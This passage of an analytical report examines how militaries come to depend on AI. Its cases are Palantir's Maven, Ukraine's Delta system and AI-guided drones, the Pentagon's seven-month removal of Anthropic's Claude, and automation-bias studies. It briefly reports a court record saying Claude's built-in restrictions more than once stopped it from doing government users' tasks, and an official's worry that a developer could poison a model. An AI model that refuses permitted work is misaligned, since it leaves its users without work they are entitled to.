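The officials who supplied these figures were also seeking funding. Stanley was addressing a House subcommittee in a year when the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. Mazol told his audience in September that funding for data centres was one of his main aims in Congress. The figures may well be accurate, but neither man had much reason to mention how often staff ignored Maven or worked around it.

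### How wartime use became a permanent programme

On 9 March, nine days after the war began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, giving it its own lasting line in the budget plan. He also moved Maven to Stanley's office and asked Michael to consider giving it a "permanent home" in a possible new office for joint command and control.

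Feinberg's order came too early in the war for the fighting to have been the main reason for it. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on its Maven contract above $1 billion in May 2025. Feinberg argued that AI-enabled decision-making should be the "cornerstone" of a long-running effort to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. Peace with Iran would not make that aim obsolete, so it would give the Pentagon no reason to review Maven.

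A program of record is harder to stop than an experiment, because it stays in the plan until somebody removes it. But Congress still votes on the money every year, and it closed Safeguard within months of the site's opening. Stanley himself told Congress that programs of record had too often delivered equipment that was obsolete on arrival. Performance may also be hard to judge. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its joint command-and-control effort and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. Without such goals, a critic would struggle to prove that Maven was no longer worth its cost.

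Maven's replacement of older systems may matter more than its place in the budget. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* quotes Stanley as saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. If those systems still work, staff could return to them, just as the air force restored manual control to back up SAGE in 1962. If the Pentagon has shut them down, it would have to build replacements before it could leave Maven. The cost of leaving, *K* in the battery example, would then have risen even though Maven itself had not changed.

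The Pentagon is also adding data on logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets to Maven. One reason is that planners found during the war in Iran that they needed better forecasts of their munitions stocks over the next 90 days. Officials who use Maven to order spare parts will want to keep it whether or not the war continues.

The Marine Corps previously limited Maven to certain units and one secret network. Terrill reports that every Marine command, including the reserves, has had access since 1 October. About 5,500 Marines, roughly 3% of the active force, used it in the month before an August training event. The Corps has also replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. A battalion could go back to writing these reports by hand within days, so this change alone creates little dependence.

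Maven is also reaching organisations with little part in the air war, such as the National Guard Bureau, which Mazol mentioned. Harper (2026) reports in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that in November the Coast Guard included Maven in its updated force plan. The Coast Guard enforces the law at sea and in peacetime belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. If it uses Maven for that work, a targeting platform will have moved into domestic law enforcement in the way that Coyne and Hall describe, and the Coast Guard's reasons for using it will not depend on whether the war with Iran is over.

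The Pentagon's plan for AI Arsenal, a network of its own data centres, would be a much larger commitment. Mazol explained that the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Stanley testified that the largest sites would draw 100 megawatts or more and train big models, while regional sites of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models for particular commands. Containers of up to one megawatt would travel with the troops. Stanley also argued for the plan by citing attacks by Iranian drones and missiles on commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war. In September Congress was still considering whether to fund the plan.

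In Dixit's model, AI Arsenal would make AI cheaper to keep. Rent for computing power is a running cost, which the Pentagon stops paying when it stops using the machines. Once it has built a data centre, it cannot recover what it spent by switching the machines off, and the remaining running costs are mostly electricity, staff and repairs. The value of an AI system could then fall further before the Pentagon had a reason to drop it. But a data centre can run many companies' models, so AI Arsenal would increase reliance on AI in general more than reliance on Palantir.

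In June the Pentagon also defended Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, against an environmental lawsuit in Mississippi that seeks to shut down the gas turbines powering it. Gungor (2026) reports that Stanley argued in a sworn statement that any disruption would threaten national security, because the military relies on the site to train and upgrade its AI. He called large data facilities "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production".

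Part of his evidence was that xAI's Grok model had helped American forces strike those 2,000 targets in 96 hours. But CSIS found that Maven's language tools had so far used models from Anthropic, which was then being removed from Pentagon work, and said it was unclear whether any rival's model would be added. The Pentagon may have used both companies' models, but if either could have done the work, the court has less reason to believe that the military cannot do without xAI.

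Stanley's statement still matters as a commitment. After telling a court under oath that it needs a supplier's data centre, a department will find it awkward to tell Congress that the supplier is easy to replace.

### The war with Iran has not ended

None of this growth shows that reliance will outlast the threat, because the threat has not passed. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad to halt military operations and begin reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil. The agreement broke down amid disputes over shipping in the strait and other issues, and fighting resumed in July, according to *عراقجي*, a report by the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News.

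In late November Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying messages between Iran and the United States, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, said there had been no new developments in the talks. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* reports that Iran was offering to reopen the strait within 48 hours if the United States lifted its naval blockade and sanctions. At about the same time, President Trump said he was not seeking an agreement and wanted a permanent end to the war, not a short peace, according to 24 Chasa's *Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report citing Reuters.

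The 100,000 users that Mazol announced in September are therefore wartime users. Even if the number keeps rising next year, that will not prove lock-in while American ships are blockading Iranian ports. The first useful evidence will come some time after a settlement, from whether use on classified networks falls and whether commands give up their licences. If a corps then trained a targeting cell that could work without Maven, that would be stronger evidence against lock-in.

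The peak in token use suggests that some of the wartime demand was temporary. If daily use has fallen by nine-tenths since the peak, staff have given up much of their AI processing without a visible crisis. This is weak evidence that they can do without it, because they may have needed it only while they were choosing hundreds of targets a day.

### Ukraine's shared map

Ukraine is fighting a larger army on its own territory, so it cannot end its need for AI by withdrawing, as the United States did when it left Laos. It has built much of its defence around drones and the software that coordinates them.

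Delta, the battle-management system at the centre of that software, combines reports from drones and other sources on a digital map. Its Vezha module streams live drone video to command centres. Another module, Mission Control, lets headquarters assign zones and flight paths to drone units and coordinate them with jammers and air defences, according to *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (Euromaidan Press, 2025). In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered the armed forces to use Delta at every level. Janes reports that he wanted it to become "the only source for all data exchange".

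Only part of Delta is AI. Its detection software takes about 2.2 seconds to spot a piece of Russian equipment and is 70% accurate for unique units, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). At that accuracy, someone still has to check what it finds. If Ukraine switched off the detection software and kept the map, its officers would have to watch more video themselves. Without the map, neighbouring units might no longer know where each other's drones were flying. Ukraine could therefore depend heavily on Delta but much less on the AI inside it. It also has a partial fallback in Kropyva, a separate system that first became popular with artillery crews and shares data with Delta, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*

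Use of Delta has grown quickly. Shmyhal said in August 2025 that the army used it to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. In June 2026 Ukrainian troops recorded over 200,000 drone hits in it, or more than 6,600 a day, according to *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a hit doesn't always destroy the target. The rise may also partly reflect better record-keeping. Army Technology notes that drone units earn points for kills, so they have reason to log every success.

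Early in 2026 Mission Control also made it possible to abolish two paper forms for reporting drone missions, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. As with the Marines' situation reports, the army could easily bring the forms back, but coordinating thousands of drone flights without a shared screen would be much harder.

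### The last 500 metres

Drone makers turned to AI guidance largely because of jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching video from its camera. Near the target, the drone flies low and close to Russian jammers, so the radio link to the pilot often fails.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it towards a moving car, selected the car on his screen and let go of the controls once the drone had locked on. For the last 500 metres, an onboard computer kept the car in view and steered towards it. The computer runs a neural network that draws on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, and the drone needs no radio link after it locks on. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone, which does not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon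 because a person still selects the target.

Long-range drones may need AI much earlier in the flight. When jammers block satellite navigation, a drone can work out where it is by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). The American-made Hornet, which can fly more than 200 kilometres, can also find, track and attack targets by itself. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September, most of them with AI guidance, according to a defence source cited in Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*.

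Ukrainian officials also publish high figures for drones as a whole. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said in June that drones caused over 90% of enemy losses (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*). In an interview published on 31 July, he put their share of Russian losses along the front at about 95% (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). By September he was attributing over 95% of battlefield strikes to them (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

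All of these figures come from a politician who championed drones, and the evidence may favour drones because they film their own attacks, while artillery strikes may go unfilmed. Even if the figures are considerably too high, drones would still be Ukraine's most important weapon.

Most of the drones used in the war in Ukraine do not seem to have AI guidance. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that there are no reliable numbers, but that AI-guided models are reportedly a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. Known orders are consistent with this. Rozouvan reports in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* that the Ukrainian company Skyfall and its Swiss-American partner Auterion began delivering 50,000 AI-guided Shrike drones in July. An American official expects Ukraine to produce between 6 and 7 million small attack drones in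 2026, so the Shrikes would be less than 1% of the total. The true share of guided drones must be higher because other companies make them too, but Ukraine currently depends far more on drones than on AI.

Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot steer without a radio. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag, but a unit that lost AI guidance could still use these drones to attack nearby targets. AI guidance has fewer substitutes when the drone is 200 kilometres away, though a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that operators were still controlling some of the long-range drones aimed at high-value targets.

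Few drones choose their own targets yet. McAuliffe describes a Russian model, the V2U, whose later versions had no equipment for communicating with an operator. Fedorov has said that Ukraine used a drone in Crimea that could choose its own target, but Ukraine does not mass-produce it. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* doubts that operators will disappear even in the medium term. He warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone may go wrong on the way and threaten civilians or its own side.

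### What Ukraine might keep after a ceasefire

A ceasefire could end most of the jamming, but Ukraine would still be short of soldiers. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) reported that Ukraine's leaders see drones as a possible solution to that shortage. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, also presented them as an answer to Russia's "considerable superiority in personnel", according to Ukrinform's *Over 66,000 enemy targets in September*. Fedorov would go further and replace much of the front-line infantry with sensors, drones and machine guns on automated turrets.

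The army in the battery example could pay to restore its gunners' lost skills, but Ukraine might not have enough soldiers even if they kept all their skills.

A peace agreement could strengthen Ukraine's case for automation if it limited soldiers but not machines. In November 2025 an American draft proposed limiting Ukraine's army to 600,000 people. A European counter-proposal raised the limit to 800,000 in peacetime, and Ukraine then used that figure in its own version. Neither the American nor the European draft specified how many drone units Ukraine would keep, so the best clues to its plans are the institutions it has already built.

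Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in June 2024. According to OSW, five of the best drone units then began to develop a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, in which drones would stop all enemy activity. A separate branch has commanders who will argue for its budget after the war, as Higgs would expect, and industry will argue for it too. Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022 and now has around 500, according to *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*, published by the state-run outlet United24 Media. The Ministry of Defence's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* reports that the government signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier.

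Exports could make those companies less dependent on orders from Kyiv. In July the government approved a scheme for selling weapons to partner countries, and by the next day it had signed six agreements. If foreign buyers keep the factories open, Ukraine can cut its own purchases without destroying the industry, and can buy again quickly if Russia attacks. In Dixit's terms, exports would reduce the cost of resuming purchases, making it less risky to cut them.

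Attack drones are also easier to give up than a radar network or a warship's gun, because most of them fly only once. If the ministry stops ordering them, the remaining stock will be used up in training or become obsolete. But a brigade that has held its line for years with drones and a handful of soldiers would have to find enough infantry to replace the drones before it could stop buying them.

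## Can a military remove an AI system it relies on?

No peacetime case yet shows whether an army will give up AI it adopted in wartime. The closest case began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Trump gave the order because of a dispute with Anthropic, and the threat was rising, so the case is a poor guide to what armies do when a threat recedes. But it is the best evidence so far of how long it takes to remove a model from a military system in use, and how much reliance remains afterwards.

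### Why the Pentagon wanted Claude out

Anthropic announced a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model cleared for classified military networks, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Reuters, in Military Times, 2026).

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what the military could do with Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account from a court petition. The Pentagon at first used Claude under a usage policy written for government, but in September 2025 it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons by themselves. He rejected the Pentagon's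 final offer on 26 February.

According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the Pentagon held that both restrictions had many grey areas and that it could not argue over individual cases with a private company. It believed its own rules should govern how it used a tool it had bought. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model".

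Experience supported some of these worries. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that Anthropic and the government had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation already under way overseas. But Anthropic later resolved those refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

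Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Shortly afterwards, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports. According to Quartz, no American company had received that label before.

### Two courts, two answers

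Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She ruled that it violated the company's freedom of speech and came from a "desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it. Anthropic argued that this definition required malice. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label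 Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again, but it would let units and contractors ask for it. Their requests would show whether they had found the replacements as good.

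If the ruling stands, the government will have a quick legal way to expel a domestic supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that agencies might use it against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Expelling a supplier this way would not reduce the need for what it provided.

### Seven months, in the middle of a war

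American forces kept using Claude against Iran. On 12 March Michael said "we can't just rip out Anthropic overnight", as quoted in The Bridge Chronicle's *Pentagon CTO Warns Anthropic’s Claude AI Could ‘Pollute’ US Military Supply Chain*. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said around the same time that his company's products still relied on the model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected to need more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

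Jain's *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (2026) reported that the Pentagon made AI deals with Nvidia, SpaceX and other companies around the start of May. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The six months ended on 27 August with the work unfinished.

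On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It gave MeriTalk the same statement.

The BBC's sources disagreed with Michael. In a report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people said the department had been using Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several also described Claude as part of Maven. If both claims were right, Maven had not fully switched away from Claude months earlier.

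The two accounts could be compatible. It is unclear from the report whether the last uses of Claude went through Maven, and Palantir may have moved most users to another model while some analysts kept using Claude. Michael didn't explain what his 90% was a percentage of, so the remaining 10% could have included some of the most heavily used tools. Neither account came from neutral sources. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was defending the outcome. The BBC's sources included defence contractors, and Reuters had found in March that contractors were among those reluctant to give up Claude.

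Michael has since sounded less definite than the October statement. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker. In May he had said that Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software security flaws, was a separate matter for the whole government. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff had used Mythos throughout the dispute. Claude had therefore probably left most military operations by early October, but it is less certain that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

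### What had to change besides the model

To replace Anthropic's model in Maven, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, a source told Reuters (CNA, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Maven contained prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Rebuilding is necessary because two models can respond differently to the same prompt. If one returns a plain list of coordinates and the other adds a sentence of explanation, the next program may fail to read the answer. Engineers have to run each workflow again and check the results.

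New models also needed security approval. In February, Claude was the only AI model running on the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

Contractors told Reuters that some military staff were stalling and that others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. One said IT staff hated the order because they had only just got people comfortable with AI. There was some reason to expect a settlement. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that Michael had to reaffirm the ban as late as 3 September, after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

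Even so, the Pentagon finished the removal in seven months, sooner than Saunders had predicted. It had some advantages. Senior officials treated the move as urgent, and xAI had signed an agreement for classified work before the order came. Anthropic also kept supplying its model throughout, as Amodei had promised, to avoid disrupting operations. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt or cut off access on the first day of the war, the military would have had no approved language model on its classified networks.

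Nobody has published the financial cost, and people disagree about the effect on performance. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. In March, a contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could have been right at the time, since new versions came out between their statements.

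In September an official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official was mostly complaining about the government's systems, which did not let them build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. A fair comparison of the models would have the same analysts do the same tasks with each one inside Maven, but no such trial is public.

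### The need for AI stayed

The Pentagon largely ended its dependence on Anthropic in about seven months. It kept Anthropic's model running until others were ready, so it remained dependent on language models.

A few people lost Claude before they had a substitute. An official told Reuters in March that some staff had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand with tools such as Excel, and that the change was wasteful. This was the closest the case came to testing functional dependence, and it suggests that staff could still do some of the work, but more slowly. A targeting cell choosing hundreds of targets a day might have fared much worse, but the Pentagon never left one without a substitute.

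Meanwhile, the military's reliance on AI spread. It went from one model on its classified systems to several. On 31 August it also added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official told Vincent in September that members of the official's team must now run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

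The dispute also did not test the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. The order making Maven a permanent programme came ten days after the order to remove Claude, the model inside it. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that the army would handle future contracts with Palantir. Palantir's engineers did much of the work of replacing Claude, so if the Pentagon ever falls out with Palantir, it will have to find someone else to do the equivalent work.

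The battery example had a single cost of leaving, *K*, the cost of going back to manual work. An army also faces a cost of changing supplier, which is usually much lower. The Pentagon has now changed supplier once for a language model, but it has not tried going back to manual work. The experience may make it less inclined to try, because an army that knows it can replace a supplier has less reason to worry about relying on AI.

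The new suppliers also set limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI that sound much like those it had rejected from another company. The wording, or who gets to interpret it, may differ in important ways, but the military could still face the same dispute with OpenAI.

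### When the supplier decides

The government chose to remove Claude. In other cases the supplier chose to end the service, and the military customer had less say over when that happened.

Google joined Project Maven in 2017 and was the first large company to leave. After thousands of employees signed a protest letter, Google told staff in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. The Pentagon had about nine months' notice, and the project was so new that few units could have depended on it. Palantir and other companies carried on the work. In February 2025, Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons, and by the end of that year the Pentagon was offering Gemini to its staff.

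Microsoft gave an Israeli intelligence unit less time. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli and Palestinian news organisations reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, and in September it cut off some of the storage and AI services the unit used. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings, within days of the first article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Storage is easier to replace than an AI model, because a recording is the same file on any company's server but a prompt may not work with another company's model.

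Ukraine has been much more exposed to decisions about Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink isn't an AI system, but units at the front use it to send drone video and to reach shared software such as Delta. In September 2022 Musk refused to extend coverage for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships near Crimea. Reuters reported in 2025 that in the same month he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage over part of the front during a Ukrainian offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The company's control helped Ukraine in February 2026, when it blocked terminals that Russian troops were using without permission.

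Ukraine cannot easily stop using Starlink, whatever it thinks of Musk. In 2025 the nearest European rival, OneWeb, had about 650 satellites, while Starlink had more than 7,000. A worldwide Starlink fault that July interrupted Ukrainian military communications for about two and a half hours, so Ukraine would have been exposed to outages even if Musk had never made a controversial decision.

The customers that coped best had a substitute readily available. None of the departures ended the military's use of the technology. Google's exit did not stop Project Maven, and the Israeli unit reportedly looked for another cloud provider.

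Some people nevertheless welcome a supplier's power to refuse, because it is one of the few outside checks on a secret programme. Without the company's terms of service, the public would have had little leverage over what Unit 8200 kept. Others object that voters did not choose Musk or Amodei, and that soldiers may die if a company withdraws a service during an operation. OpenAI takes a middle position, saying that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". After the appeals court's ruling, an American supplier that insists on limits risks losing its military business, so fewer may do so.

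### Making a supplier easier to replace

Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon's main remedy has been to use several.

The battery example gives a rough value for a second supplier. In wartime, the battery's automated system prevents $100 million a year more damage than a practised manual crew could. If its only supplier leaves and a replacement takes seven months, the army loses about $58 million of protection, even with a practised crew taking over at once. With a second product already approved and ready within a month, it loses about $8 million. If the chance of losing the supplier is 10% a year, the army should be willing to pay up to $5 million a year to keep the second product ready, or more if it has no practised crew.

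A second supplier helps less with problems that both suppliers share. Contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic don't help if both companies object to the same use. Every model inside Maven also depends on Palantir's platform and the servers it runs on. Each extra model costs money to certify, and to retest whenever its maker updates it.

Public ownership would deal with some of these shared problems. The government already owns the drone video and intelligence reports that go into Maven, but to stop using Palantir's software it would also need the links between records and the steps that turn a detection into a proposed strike, which that software contains. Under US procurement rules, the government usually gets broad rights in software that it paid a company to develop, but only a licence for a commercial product that the company developed with its own money. Palantir sells its platform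 as a commercial product. In 2016 it successfully sued the army for planning a new intelligence system without properly considering commercial ones.

A government that owned the whole platform would have to maintain it, and governments have a mixed record of doing that. The air force controlled SAGE for a quarter of a century and was still buying vacuum tubes for it at the end. The Pentagon would spend less by owning the records and workflows, in a format that other software can read, and renting the rest.

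Standard interfaces would let engineers connect a new model without rewriting the programs that use it. They would not make the new model behave like the old one, so the Pentagon would also need a large set of tasks with known answers, such as images labelled by experienced analysts. It could run each candidate model on the same set and see within days how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

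Any of these measures could fail in use, which is the argument for testing them. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks and other financial firms to keep tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers they depend on most. An army could hold two kinds of drill. In the first, a unit would lose its usual model without warning and have to switch to a rival's. In the second, it would lose AI altogether and have to rely on whatever manual skills its staff had kept. A unit could pass the first drill every year and still be unable to work without AI. The removal of Claude was like the first drill, but spread over seven months.

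### What American rules require

The Pentagon's rules are more specific about switching off a weapon than about removing a system from use. Directive 3000.09, as issued in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate their functions. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. The directive also repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

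These rules would help a crew whose gun had started to track an airliner, but they don't require the navy to show that the ship could defend itself with the gun switched off. The directive also applies to weapons, so it does not cover decision-support software such as Maven.

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive's review process. It also sets up a committee to study military use of more advanced AI. These measures could keep Congress better informed, but they don't make a system easier to remove. Before passing the act, Congress dropped proposals to give the armed forces more of the technical information they need to repair their own equipment. The proposals mainly concerned vehicles and aircraft, but the armed forces have a similar problem with software that only its maker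 can maintain.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, deals more directly with suppliers. It calls for contract clauses that would require a company to get federal approval before disabling a critical system, which could protect the military from a decision like Microsoft's. These clauses would not have prevented the quarrel with Anthropic, which went on supplying Claude and refused only to change its terms. Like the memorandum's call for diverse suppliers, they protect the military from losing AI but don't prepare it to work without AI.

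Other rules deal with lock-in to a supplier. Federal law requires major weapons programmes to use modular designs with standard interfaces where practicable, so that the Pentagon can replace one company's component with another's. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directs civilian agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI, for example with contract terms on moving their data and models elsewhere, but it exempts national security systems. None of these rules requires a military unit to show that it can still do its job with the AI switched off.

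## Do forces lose the ability to work without the system?

A unit that switches off its AI system needs people who can do the job by hand. Years of using the system may have led them to trust its output too much while it is running (automation bias) and to forget how to do the work themselves (skill decay). Only skill decay directly raises the cost of leaving in Dixit's model, but automation bias could speed it up, because an operator who stops checking the system's answers also stops practising how to reach them.

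Researchers have tested automation bias on military tasks. The better studies of skill decay involve airline pilots and doctors.

### Who follows a machine's advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's. Participants practised on five pictures and found out immediately whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

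After most answers, a supposed teammate gave advice, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. When no advice came, the first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI program or a human analyst, whether its training was complete or still under way, and whether its advice was right.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with knowledge of AI. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after seeing its advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

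Less skilled participants also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got no practice pictures right did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. Soldiers who lose a skill may therefore rely more on the system that replaced it. But the experiment compared people with different levels of skill and did not follow anyone whose skill declined.

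The main weakness is that the curve mixes automation bias with sensible use of help, since the advice was often right and changing an answer was not always a mistake. The curve's upper end is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, using only the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's answer by eye.

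The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of all trials, so this error was much more common in this experiment than following wrong advice.

The result is mildly reassuring about young officers. However, the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers also say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the difference.

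A survey of about twelve minutes also cannot reproduce months of work with a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. If so, a crew may check a good air-defence system less carefully than a mediocre one and be less ready for its rare mistakes.

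### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft by radar and can fire by itself in one of its modes, but in this case the captain gave the order.

Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor when the USS Vincennes shot it down. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian patrol boats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew misread the data from Aegis and concluded that a fighter was diving towards them. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances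 Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

This was the opposite of automation bias. Aegis had the correct data, and a crew that accepted it without question would probably not have shot down the airliner.

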